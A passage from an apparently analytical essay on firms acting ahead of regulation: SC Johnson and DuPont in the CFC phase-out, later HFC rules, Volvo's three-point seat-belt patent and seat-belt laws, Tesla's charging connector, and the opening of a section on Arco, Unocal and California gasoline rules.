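Sam Johnson said another chief executive once stood up in a meeting and yelled that Johnson was going to ruin the industry. According to SC Johnson, other executives called him reckless and irresponsible. These stories come from the company, but other sources show that the industry wanted to wait for more research. The chemical industry had accused the federal task force of "pre-judging" the issue, as Schulz reported, and argued that CFCs were innocent until proven guilty. CFC producers funded over $1.5 million of research in 1975 and expected to spend more than $5 million over three years, according to the trade journal Perfumer & Flavorist (1976). Companies that were telling the public to wait for the results had good reason to resent a competitor that advertised the danger.

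Many aerosol producers switched before they had to. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), a press release issued when the ban took effect, told consumers that they might not notice any difference because many producers had already changed to other gases or to mechanical pumps. It did not name those producers. SC Johnson says only that it was well established in CFC-free products by the time its competitors caught up. Without names and dates, it is impossible to tell which companies were responding to SC Johnson and which had already begun to change.

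Companies that were slow to replace CFCs worried about losing market share. The FDA's final rule, in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I* (2024) folder, summarizes comments that a short phase-out could favor whichever firm found an alternative first. The FDA rejected the objection because most products on the market already had a version without CFCs.

### Why use fell before the ban

CFC releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA. This 41 percent drop came before the ban, but it may have happened partly because companies could see that a ban was likely.

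SC Johnson's own withdrawal can explain only a small part of the decline. If household products and all other non-personal sprays accounted for 7 percent of releases, they emitted about 36 million pounds in 1973. Even if SC Johnson had made all those cans, eliminating them would explain only about a sixth of the 211-million-pound decline. The company was only the fifth-largest American aerosol manufacturer, so its share was presumably far lower. Most of the decline must have come from hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, which other companies mostly made, so if SC Johnson had a large effect, it was through its example.

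Consumers had begun to buy fewer sprays before SC Johnson acted. Total aerosol sales fell by 5 to 10 percent in 1974, although the task force could not tell whether the cause was public concern, the recession or a saturated market. Americans bought about 3 billion spray cans in 1973, and by 1977 the agencies were using a figure of 2.4 billion a year. If sales of CFC sprays had fallen at the same rate, CFC use would have dropped by about a fifth, which is half of the actual decline. The other half came either from manufacturers changing propellants or from consumers giving up hair sprays and deodorants faster than other aerosols.

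Singer credits the entire fall to consumer choice, but manufacturers also contributed by changing what was in the can. Consumers could also avoid all sprays more easily than they could identify the harmful ones. Until October 1977, when the FDA began requiring a warning on cans containing CFCs, shoppers who wanted a CFC-free spray depended on voluntary labels like SC Johnson's. The company's label may therefore have led people who feared aerosols in general to choose CFC-free ones, though no sales figures show how many it influenced.

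Resources also blamed bad publicity. It reported that worldwide use of CFCs fell by about 15 percent between 1974 and 1975, with the entire decrease in the United States. But 15 percent of the roughly 1.7 billion pounds that the world produced in 1973 is about 255 million pounds, more than the whole decline in American aerosol releases by 1977. Either the estimate is too high or the recession also reduced CFC use in refrigeration and foam.

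If the timing is roughly right, though, much of the decline came before the agencies announced their plans in October 1976. This suggests that consumer alarm explains the 1975 decline better than the expected law does. But the task force had named January 1978 as a possible date for restrictions, and a manufacturer that needed a year or two to test a substitute had reason to start early. The EPA's figures cover only 1973 and 1977, so they cannot show whether the decline sped up after SC Johnson's announcement, the Academy's report or the proposed rules.

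There is also little sign that SC Johnson brought the ban forward. In July 1975 the CPSC was waiting for better evidence that CFCs did harm. The Academy's report supplied that evidence, which a signal about costs, as in Denicolò's model, could not have done. Voluntary switching mattered more once the agencies had decided to act. In its final rule, the FDA cited the substitutions industry had already made as evidence that better alternatives were becoming available. SC Johnson was one of many companies that had made them.

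### The limited response in Europe

Most European governments did not follow the United States. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) emphasized the need to coordinate research. When the American ban began, Sweden was preparing to stop the use of CFCs in sprays from June 1979, while the Netherlands required only labels. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) records that the European Community's governments adopted a joint decision on CFCs in March 1980, which was almost a year after the last stage of the American ban.

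SC Johnson had also changed its products in other countries, but the reported decrease in 1975 was entirely in the United States. This suggests that one manufacturer's example had little effect where the public was less alarmed and no government was preparing a ban. The comparison is imperfect, because the company advertised its decision in The New York Times and may have had few customers in some foreign markets.

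## DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs, 1986 to 1992

DuPont changed its position on CFCs three times in five years. In 1986 it supported a worldwide limit on emissions, in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs, and in 1991 it moved its deadline several years earlier. Each time it went further than the law then required, but it also had commercial reasons. Between these changes, it argued against going faster.

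### A large producer with thin margins

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study that drew on help from DuPont officials, reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. The American switch away from CFC aerosols left its plants with excess capacity. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to offer large customers substantial discounts. European companies continued to sell CFCs for spray cans. By 1987 CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*).

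On June 30, 1975, less than two weeks after SC Johnson's announcement, DuPont said in a New York Times advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that some CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. Greenpeace reproduced the text in *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's conduct. The promise left DuPont to judge which evidence was reputable, and for almost 13 years it found the evidence insufficient.

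DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. Its chemists found several candidates, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its restrictions beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organize a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The threat of regulation soon faded, as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes could never compete because they cost more than CFCs. DuPont could therefore sell a replacement only if a law took CFCs off the market.

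### September 1986: support for a worldwide limit

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole" or yet proved what caused it. CFC production was growing again, because refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the lost aerosol sales. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began modeling what continued growth would do. Almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

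That September DuPont published a statement supporting an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate danger at current levels, but it accepted that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. It therefore asked for a cap that applied to every country.

In the same statement, DuPont also admitted that it believed substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, given the "necessary incentives." This admission was more consequential, because the EPA and environmental groups could now argue that a complete phase-out was practical. They pressed for one within a decade, while DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years. DuPont eventually supported the 50 percent cut that governments agreed on in Montreal in September 1987.

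Falkner credits DuPont with breaking the industry's united front on its own. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more careful process, in which DuPont worked through the Alliance to win over its customers and let the Alliance announce the new position first. In Europe, where DuPont had less influence, chemical companies suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and that it wanted a treaty in order to exploit it.

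### March 1988: a promise to stop

According to the NJIT chronology, three US senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused on March 4. He stood by the 1975 promise but wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions."

On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Earlier models had predicted such losses only for the future. McFarland, the panel's only member from industry, and Steed recommended that DuPont cut back production. On March 24 the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

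Accounts differ on whether DuPont set a date. It gave none at first, but adopted 2000 as its target in the months after the announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* (1988) reported a month after the announcement that DuPont "gave no timetable." A spokeswoman expected most CFCs to be gone by the end of the century, but only if the company could develop nontoxic substitutes and a commercial way to make them. By August, DuPont was aiming to eliminate the two most widely used compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, by 2000, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* (1988). Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC business, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (1988) that the company was committed to a total phase-out by the turn of the century.

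Testifying to Congress for DuPont, McFarland (2007) said in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* that the company had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally," more than two years before governments agreed to a phase-out. He is right about the order of events, but DuPont kept making CFCs in the meantime, and it could easily have delayed acting on a promise that had no date.

Mike Harris, a representative of DuPont's British rival Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), said it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually disappear, and he did not regard the announcement as a major shift. Maxwell and Briscoe largely agree, because DuPont had been moving toward substitutes since 1986. One DuPont vice-president had urged colleagues to announce quickly because another producer would otherwise do so first and take the credit. But the change was bigger than Harris suggested, since the treaty signed six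 months earlier would have left half the market in place, and Heckert had rejected deep cuts only 20 days before the announcement.

### What other companies and governments did next

In April 1988, fifteen makers of foam food containers pledged to stop using CFCs by the end of the year. Environmentalists hoped other industries would follow, although these companies accounted for only about 2 percent of American CFC use. McDonald's and other chains had warned that they would stop buying packaging made with CFCs, and DuPont and Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, were already selling a substitute. DuPont's example was therefore probably not the container makers' main reason for the pledge.

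There is a stronger case that DuPont influenced other producers and officials in Washington. By August, Allied-Signal and Pennwalt, two of the other four American producers, had said they would leave the CFC business, though neither gave a date. In September the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, called for a complete phase-out for the first time, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described as a major policy change. Thomas had welcomed DuPont's announcement as a sign that substitutes could soon be available. But he had also seen the Ozone Trends Panel's findings, and a bill to eliminate 95 percent of CFCs by 1996 was already before a Senate committee.

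Falkner argues that DuPont's decision changed what negotiators thought was possible. Governments had no research programs to find substitutes and depended on the chemical companies to tell them what was feasible. Once the largest producer had said it could stop making CFCs, others had difficulty arguing that stopping was impossible. This is close to what the signaling model predicts, except that DuPont kept selling CFCs while it signaled with a promise and research spending (over $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989).

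Hoechst, Germany's leading producer, soon moved faster than DuPont. It endorsed a phase-out of CFCs in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut. It first planned to finish by 1999, then in April 1989 moved the date to 1995. It stopped making them in 1994, before any other chemical company. The German government also pressed the rest of the European Community to speed up. In March 1989 the Community's governments agreed to ban the main CFCs by 2000. President George H. W. Bush made a similar commitment the next day, provided that safe substitutes were available.

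When the treaty's members met in London in June 1990, they therefore argued mainly about the phase-out date. The European Community proposed 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. Falkner traces much of this difference to the companies. Hoechst was ready to stop early, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was achievable. The London amendments set the deadline at 2000, so DuPont, the first company to promise a phase-out, had helped secure the later date.

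The amendments also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the phase-out. Those countries wanted access to the new technology too, but the treaty did not require DuPont or anyone else to license it.

### How 1996 became acceptable

Five months before the London meeting, DuPont testified in Congress that ending CFC production by July 1, 1996, would cause "severe economic and social disruption." The quotation comes from the Energy and Commerce Committee's *Industry Claims about the Costs of the Clean Air Act* (2009), a one-sided fact sheet of industry forecasts that turned out wrong. DuPont soon contradicted its own forecast. In October 1991 it adopted deadlines of 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* reported that the company was responding to United Nations findings that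 the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected.

DuPont's commercial position had changed in the same period. In 1989 it planned to start commercial production of HFC-134a, a leading CFC substitute, by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI. A company that has built a plant to make a substitute has less reason to want CFCs to stay on the market. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont executives encouraged the EPA in 1991 to speed up the legal timetable, and Bush then announced that American production would end by December 31, 1995. The American Institute of Physics dates Bush's decision to 1992, before the Copenhagen meeting.

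DuPont later planned to stop making CFCs even sooner, in 1994, but the government asked it to continue for another year. The air conditioners in 140 million vehicles from American carmakers needed CFCs for servicing, and officials feared voters would blame them for the higher cost.

### Science, regulation and profit

DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the 1988 decision in the week they made it. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas also gives scientists much of the credit. He argues that a network of researchers and officials who shared a view of the problem influenced both DuPont and the US government, and through them everyone else.

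The timing in March 1988 supports this explanation, since the panel's report was the only major event between Heckert's refusal and the announcement. But Falkner points out that the report did not call for any particular policy, and most industries that used CFCs continued to defend the 50 percent cut. Bedsole's recollection may also be accurate without settling the matter, because DuPont had worked out the commercial consequences two years earlier and had no need to do so again.

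Fear of American regulation explains more of the 1986 decision. EPA officials were saying that chlorine would keep accumulating in the atmosphere unless CFC production fell by 85 percent at once. Steed and the director of the Alliance thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont had already seen the effect of restrictions in only one large country. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that US producers lost about 20 percent of the world market because of the American aerosol ban. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors and was likely to be milder than domestic rules. In 1987 DuPont testified against "unilateral regulation" while supporting the treaty talks. In this respect it was using an international rule to avoid a stricter national one, which resembles pre-emption.

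The third explanation is profit. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become bulk commodities with many producers. The substitutes needed difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, an increase customers could absorb because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Glas said that with most of a $3 billion market about to disappear under regulation, "there is a tremendous market potential."

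The profit DuPont could expect depended on what the substitutes cost to make. In 1987 a team of experts assembled by the EPA put this at 3 to 5 times the cost of CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Suppose CFCs sold for $1.50 a kilogram, and a substitute cost four times that to make and sold for seven and a half times as much as CFCs. Each kilogram would leave $5.25 for research and profit, 3.5 times the price of a kilogram of CFC. If the substitute instead cost five times the CFC price to make and sold for the same amount, nothing would be left. The estimates come from different sources and are only a rough guide, but they show why DuPont could hope to earn more from a smaller market but could not be sure of it.

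DuPont faced a real risk in March 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the company thought substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration were at least five years away, and that a promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont also had a safer way to make money, because the EPA estimated that shortages under the original treaty would bring the five American producers about $7 billion. An analyst told the Christian Science Monitor that DuPont's CFC profits had already risen by 50 percent in 1987. A company interested only in profiting from shortages would have defended the treaty's 50 percent cut.

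The dates count against a popular version of the profit explanation, that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents had expired. The company had introduced CFCs in the 1930s, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the original ones had run out decades before 1986. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had not influenced them, though they had an obvious reason to deny it. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme, said in 1990 that chemical companies had supported the treaty because it opened a market for new compounds to replace CFCs that were no longer under patent. DuPont's long resistance to regulation makes it very hard to believe a more extreme theory, that chemical companies invented the ozone problem to sell replacements, which Andersen and colleagues say was spread by people who denied the problem.

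Profit best explains why DuPont, with its large research budget and head start, moved before most of its rivals, but it does not explain why the company dropped its substitutes program when political pressure eased and revived it when the pressure returned. An expensive replacement would have had no market without the science and the threat of regulation. Giving up CFCs was also a small sacrifice, at least for Hoechst, which moved almost as early and earned only about 0.5 percent of its revenue from them.

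### Where the profit plan failed

DuPont expected to lose some customers but to keep most of those who needed something like a CFC. It misjudged the electronics industry, which used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards and was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1988 AT&T and a smaller company, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner derived from natural materials could clean the boards instead. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Pledges to Halt CFC Emissions by '94* reported the following year that AT&T had pledged to end CFC emissions from all its manufacturing by 1994. Other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. An environmental manager at one electronics company said that "the writing was on the wall" and that his industry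 preferred to move at its own pace. The phase-out announcements had helped persuade these customers to leave before DuPont had a replacement to sell them.

European aerosol makers also stopped using CFCs. Chemical companies had offered them HCFC-22, a relative of CFCs. HCFCs contain hydrogen, which makes most of them break down before they reach the ozone layer, but they still do some damage. After Johnson Wax and another company began advertising "ozone friendly" sprays, the rest of the European industry switched to hydrocarbons, which were also cheaper.

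Congress then imposed a rising tax on the remaining CFCs to take part of the windfall that sellers gained from the restricted supply.

Restrictions on HCFCs threatened the plan more directly. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, and it warned Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress nevertheless limited HCFCs in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22. The producers did better in the treaty talks. In London, governments adopted only a voluntary goal of ending HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In Copenhagen in 1992, they agreed on binding limits that still allowed some use in large air conditioners until 2030.

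Refrigeration was the plan's main success. Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers worked closely with the chemical companies and generally bought their substitutes, first HCFCs and then HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. But Greenpeace helped a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer produce refrigerators cooled with hydrocarbons, and by 1996 such systems had 90 percent of the German household market. Falkner concludes that the chemical producers kept most of the market for replacement refrigerants but never found a solution that left them better off all round. They would have preferred to keep selling CFCs.

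### Replacing the replacements

Many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and DuPont responded much as it had to ozone depletion. In February 2006 it announced that it had identified refrigerants for car air conditioners with only about 3 percent of the warming effect of HFC-134a, which European rules were going to bar from new car models starting in 2011. In May 2007 McFarland asked Congress to cap HFCs based on their warming effect, which would favor the new products. Patents mattered more this time because DuPont and Honeywell, the successor to Allied-Signal, held them on the leading replacements.

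DuPont spun off its refrigerant business as Chemours in 2015. Chemours and Honeywell, successors to two of the main American CFC producers, supported the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. They also supported the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. As with CFCs, the companies were backing legal limits on their own older products.

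A supporter of the HFC bill told a House hearing that it would reduce HFC production and consumption to 15 percent of a baseline from 2036, without banning them (U.S. Congress, 2020). The bill was modeled on the 1990 ozone legislation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in *Questions for the Record* that the bill would shift the market to costlier refrigerants and equipment. The CFC phase-out had much the same effect, which was part of the reason producers supported both.

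The law survived a legal challenge in June 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear a case against the EPA's use of it (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). But in May the EPA had relaxed one of the main rules under the act, giving industries five more years to make the change (Chemnick 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*). Officials said this would relieve businesses of a burden.

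Many of those businesses objected. Trade groups for the heating and cooling industry sued to keep the original deadlines, and HARDI, which represents distributors, called the change "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone (2026), in *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). In August, industry groups asked the court to speed up the case, arguing that the delay harmed manufacturers that had already invested to comply (Cheuk (2026), in *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*).

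These lawsuits are better evidence about companies that make and sell equipment than about refrigerant producers. In 1988 appliance makers worried that DuPont would leave them without a refrigerant. By 2026 equipment manufacturers had paid for the new technology, and a delay would help competitors that had not.

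## Volvo's seat-belt patent and the laws that followed

DuPont and Honeywell stood to profit from limits on HFCs because they held patents on the leading replacements. Volvo, by contrast, has a reputation for giving up the profits from a patent. In 1959 it put a new kind of seat belt in its cars, and it says it let every other carmaker use the patent free of charge. The patent and the later laws are well documented, but there is much less evidence about the free offer.

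### From the power company's belt to Bohlin's

Sweden's state power company, Vattenfall, worked on seat belts before Volvo did. In the early 1950s it had about 1,500 vehicles and a growing number of travel accidents among its staff. According to Vattenfall, when it asked its vehicle suppliers about belts, they answered that belts would make motorists think driving was dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers then designed a single diagonal chest strap. The company began fitting belts in 1956, and its medical adviser recommended them to Gunnar Engellau, the new head of Volvo.

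Volvo made a diagonal belt standard in its sport models in 1958. Its accident investigators soon found that people wearing it could be thrown out when a door opened, or could slide forward under the strap. The lap belts common in the United States held the hips but let the head and chest swing forward, and in a violent crash they could injure the abdomen. Engellau asked Nils Bohlin, who had designed ejection seats at Saab, for a better belt.

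Volvo applied for the US patent *Safety belt* in August 1959 and received it in July 1962. In it, Bohlin acknowledged that others had already combined a chest strap with a hip strap. He objected that existing versions pressed down on the spine and put much of the load on the seat's backrest, which could bend or break loose. His belt was anchored to the car itself, at one point behind the shoulder and two points on the floor. The strap ran from the shoulder across the chest to a fastening beside the opposite hip, then back across the hips to the floor.

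The patent had two claims. The first covered the three mountings together with a continuous sling that unfastened at the floor, where the chest and hip straps met. The second added that the sling was a single length of strap that slid through the fastening. Volvo did not own the general idea of a three-point belt, and its patent cites an earlier American patent in the name of Elizabeth Griswold.

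Griswold's belt was Y-shaped. In belts of this type sold in the 1960s, the two straps met at a buckle on a short extra strap, so the buckle could ride up and pull the lap strap off the pelvis into the abdomen. Bohlin's belt formed a V, with its point fixed to the car, low beside the hip. In *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (1981), Bohlin blamed the Y-shaped type entirely for the abdominal injuries that researchers had linked to three-point belts. He was defending his own design, but Swedish regulators had effectively excluded the Y-shaped belt in 1966.

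The patent's value is uncertain. Swedish examiners doubted that Bohlin's belt was new, because another three-point belt already existed (the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*). A rival Swedish firm received a patent on a three-point belt in 1961 and lost it in 1965, when a competitor showed that Saab's rally cars had used such belts before the firm applied (Autoliv's *Why not to wear a seatbelt?*). Bohlin's claims covered a particular arrangement and might have survived a similar challenge, but a carmaker that did not want to pay Volvo had other belts to choose from.

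### The evidence that Volvo gave the patent away

Volvo did patent the belt, though some retellings say it didn't. The more common version is that Volvo opened its patent to everyone in 1959. Volvo Cars said in *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, a press release for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, that it had "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile from an American program that honors inventors, places the decision around 1963. Volvo had no American patent to open in 1959 because its application was still pending.

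The best-known explanation for the giveaway is that the belt "had more value as a free life saving tool than something to profit from." The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced those words to a 2013 article by a British car business. It still concluded that the giveaway was well documented, but cited only Volvo's 2009 release and later press articles. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* repeats the claim without a date. Calloway's *Volvo Patented the Three-Point Seat Belt in 1959* is more emphatic, describing a company that knowingly declined a fortune. None of these accounts quotes a license, a company decision or an announcement from the time.

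Several earlier accounts do not mention a free patent. Bohlin (1977) reviewed the belt's history in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* without mentioning one. In his 1981 paper, he wrote with obvious pride about Volvo's influence and listed the company's belt milestones year by year, but did not include a free patent. His 2002 obituary in the Los Angeles Times, *Nils Bohlin, 82; Swede Invented Lifesaving 3-Point Car Safety Belt*, does not mention one either, nor does a 2005 release in which Volvo Cars boasted that there was "a little bit of 'Volvo'" in every vehicle on American roads.

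Bohlin was writing for safety researchers and may have thought licensing irrelevant. None of the accounts describes Volvo charging or suing a rival, so Volvo probably did let others use the design, but it may have done so just by not enforcing the patent. Volvo would then have given up the same royalties as with a public offer, but a cautious competitor would have had no promise to rely on.

### Slow adoption by rivals

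Bohlin's 1981 history contradicts the claim in Volvo's 2009 release that the design soon spread around the world because the patent was open. Until the mid-1960s the diagonal belt was the most common type in Sweden, and three-point belts were found almost entirely in Volvos. The belt maker Klippan did not adopt Volvo's approach until 1964. Many other manufacturers, in Sweden and abroad, chose the Y-shaped belt because it was easier to install and market.

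Volvo probably had more influence on whether cars had belts at all. By 1962 more than 60 percent of cars in Sweden had some kind of belt in front, and Bohlin thought Volvo's decision to make belts standard had pushed its competitors. The press, television and motoring organizations were also promoting belts, and the government had been testing and approving them since 1958.

Swedish law later followed Volvo's design more closely. The 1966 rules prohibited the diagonal belt for seats next to a door, as well as the Y-shaped belt, and three-point belts became compulsory in front seats from the 1969 model year. Bohlin said the 1966 rules largely adopted Volvo's thinking. He was not a neutral source, but the order of events supports his claim, and the industry worked closely with the regulators.

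### What the laws required

Laws on fitting belts generally came years before laws on wearing them.

| Place | Belts required in front seats of new cars | Wearing required in front seats |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Three-point belt from the 1969 model year | January 1975 |
| West Germany | Belts from January 1974 | 1976, with a fine from August 1984 |
| United States | Lap and shoulder belts from January 1968; combined three-point belt from the 1974 model year | State by state, starting with New York in December 1984 |

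The first American federal standard on seat belts, in force from March 1, 1967, set requirements for the belts themselves, such as the strength of the webbing and buckles, but did not require carmakers to install them. A second standard, for cars built on or after January 1, 1968, required a lap belt at every seat. It also required a shoulder belt at the outer front seats if an occupant's head could hit the frame above the windshield, which in practice meant in cars with a fixed roof.

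The rule allowed the shoulder belt to be a separate strap with its own buckle, although Lemelson-MIT describes it as a requirement for three-point belts. Most American carmakers met the rule that way for about six years, without using Bohlin's continuous sling. Starting with the 1974 models, the outer front seats had to have a combined belt with a shoulder strap that could not be detached. Volvo's US patent still had more than five years to run, so free use would have saved American carmakers the most money between then and 1979.

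### What else drove the American law

The states acted before the federal government. In 1961 Wisconsin passed a law requiring front belts in new cars, and New York required anchorages where owners could attach them. Other states followed, and by early 1964 American carmakers were fitting front lap belts as standard. That year Congress told the agency that buys the federal government's cars to set safety requirements for them.

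The lawyer Ralph Nader then turned car safety into a national issue. His 1965 book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, attacked the industry for neglecting it. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologized before a Senate subcommittee. In September Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government the power to set the 1967 and 1968 standards. Volvo had little to do with this. It sold few cars in the United States and had made the three-point belt standard in them only in 1963.

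Volvo's crash data may have mattered more than its patent. In *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, Bohlin (1967) reported that nobody wearing a belt had died in a crash below 60 miles per hour, while people without belts had died at every speed. He wrote in 1977 that, as far as he understood, the study was decisive in the American debate over whether to keep the shoulder-belt rule. By that account, Volvo helped defend a rule that regulators had already drafted. Lemelson-MIT gives the study a larger role, saying it helped inspire the rule. Bohlin also believed that the study influenced Australia's laws on wearing belts.

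Some accounts of the study give a larger reduction in injuries than Bohlin did. In 1977 he put it at about 50 percent or somewhat more, depending on speed. Lemelson-MIT gives up to 75 percent, and a 1968 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Value of Belts*, gives up to 90 percent. The same report noted that a British study had found little difference between three-point and diagonal belts. Only 26 percent of the people in Bohlin's study had worn their belts, although almost all the cars had them, and those who chose to wear them may also have driven more carefully.

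Laws requiring people to wear seat belts greatly increased their use. In Sweden, belt use in then-recent Volvo models rose from about 70 percent to 95 percent when wearing them became compulsory in 1975. In Germany, use rose from around 60 percent to over 90 percent after the government introduced a fine for not wearing them, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. In the United States, only 14 percent of people wore belts in 1984, 16 years after the rule requiring cars to have them took effect.

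### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Ford had tried to sell safety in the United States three years before Volvo introduced Bohlin's belt. Its 1956 models came with door latches less likely to burst open and a steering wheel designed to do less damage to the driver's chest. Buyers could pay extra for lap belts and for padding on the dashboard and sun visors. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division and later became secretary of defense, made this "Lifeguard" package central to that year's advertising.

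Estimates of the share of buyers who ordered the belts range from about 2 to 14 percent. The padding was much more popular. Nader and later writers reported that General Motors executives privately urged Ford to stop, fearing that talk of crashes would scare customers away from cars in general. Vattenfall's suppliers had made the same argument. The evidence for these conversations is mostly secondhand, but Ford did return to advertising style and power during the model year.

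The industry concluded from this campaign that safety doesn't sell. Henry Ford II is often said to have remarked that McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Production figures give the industry's conclusion little support. Chevrolet, General Motors' largest brand, made about 1.70 million cars in the 1955 model year and 1.57 million in 1956, a fall of 8 percent. Ford went from about 1.45 million to 1.41 million, a fall of 3 percent. Chevrolet's lead therefore shrank from about 250,000 cars before the campaign to 160,000 during it. Styling and prices also affected these totals, so they do not show that safety helped Ford, but they make it hard to argue that safety drove buyers away.

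### Giving away a design

Unlike a company that withdraws a product, Volvo gave up only possible license income and perhaps some of its advantage as the maker of the safer car. Its rivals' costs fell, whereas Salop and Scheffman described a strategy of raising rivals' costs.

Waiving a patent royalty does not always change what rivals do. Suppose a belt costs $10 to install and the patent holder charges a $2 royalty. A rival will install it only if buyers will pay at least $12 more for the car. Waiving the royalty lowers that figure to $10, which changes the rival's decision only if buyers value the belt at between $10 and $12. If they value it at $5, nobody installs it even when the design is free. That was probably close to the case in the early 1960s, when few people wore belts. Once a law requires the belt, every carmaker has to install it, and the waiver saves each of them $2 per belt.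 The waiver can also make the law easier to pass, because officials need not worry about forcing a whole industry to pay one company. The oil company Unocal later tried to collect such payments by enforcing its gasoline patents.

Tesla's charging connector, a recent example of an opened design, spread much faster. In November 2022 Tesla published the specifications of its plug, renamed it the North American Charging Standard and invited other companies to use it. Most of its competitors in the United States used a different plug, and for six months no major carmaker switched. Then Ford agreed to adopt the connector in a deal that gave its drivers access to about 12,000 Tesla fast chargers. Most of the industry followed within nine months.

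| Carmaker | Announced that it would adopt Tesla's connector |
|---|---|
| Ford | May 2023 |
| General Motors | June 2023 |
| Volvo Cars | June 2023 |
| Mercedes-Benz | July 2023 |
| Toyota | October 2023 |
| Volkswagen | December 2023 |
| Stellantis | February 2024 |

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a first technical version of the standard in December 2023.

The six-month wait suggests that carmakers wanted the chargers more than the plug. Tesla also gained, since drivers of other brands would now pay to charge at its stations, so opening the connector took little self-restraint. Volvo had no comparable network to offer in 1959, so a carmaker that copied its belt got only the belt, and most buyers were not yet asking for one.

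## Arco, Unocal and California's cleaner-gasoline rules

In the early 1990s, two oil companies gave California's air regulator evidence about cleaner gasoline. Arco asked the state to make Arco's new formula the standard for everyone. Unocal shared research without disclosing that it had applied for a patent, which would cover much of the gasoline the state later required.

### Arco's three formulas

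California first considered replacing gasoline. A 1987 state law created a panel to study methanol and other alternative fuels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, says in its *Complaint* against Unocal that oil executives promised a gasoline cleaner and cheaper than methanol, and that the panel recommended exploring it. Every refiner therefore had a reason to show that gasoline could be clean enough.

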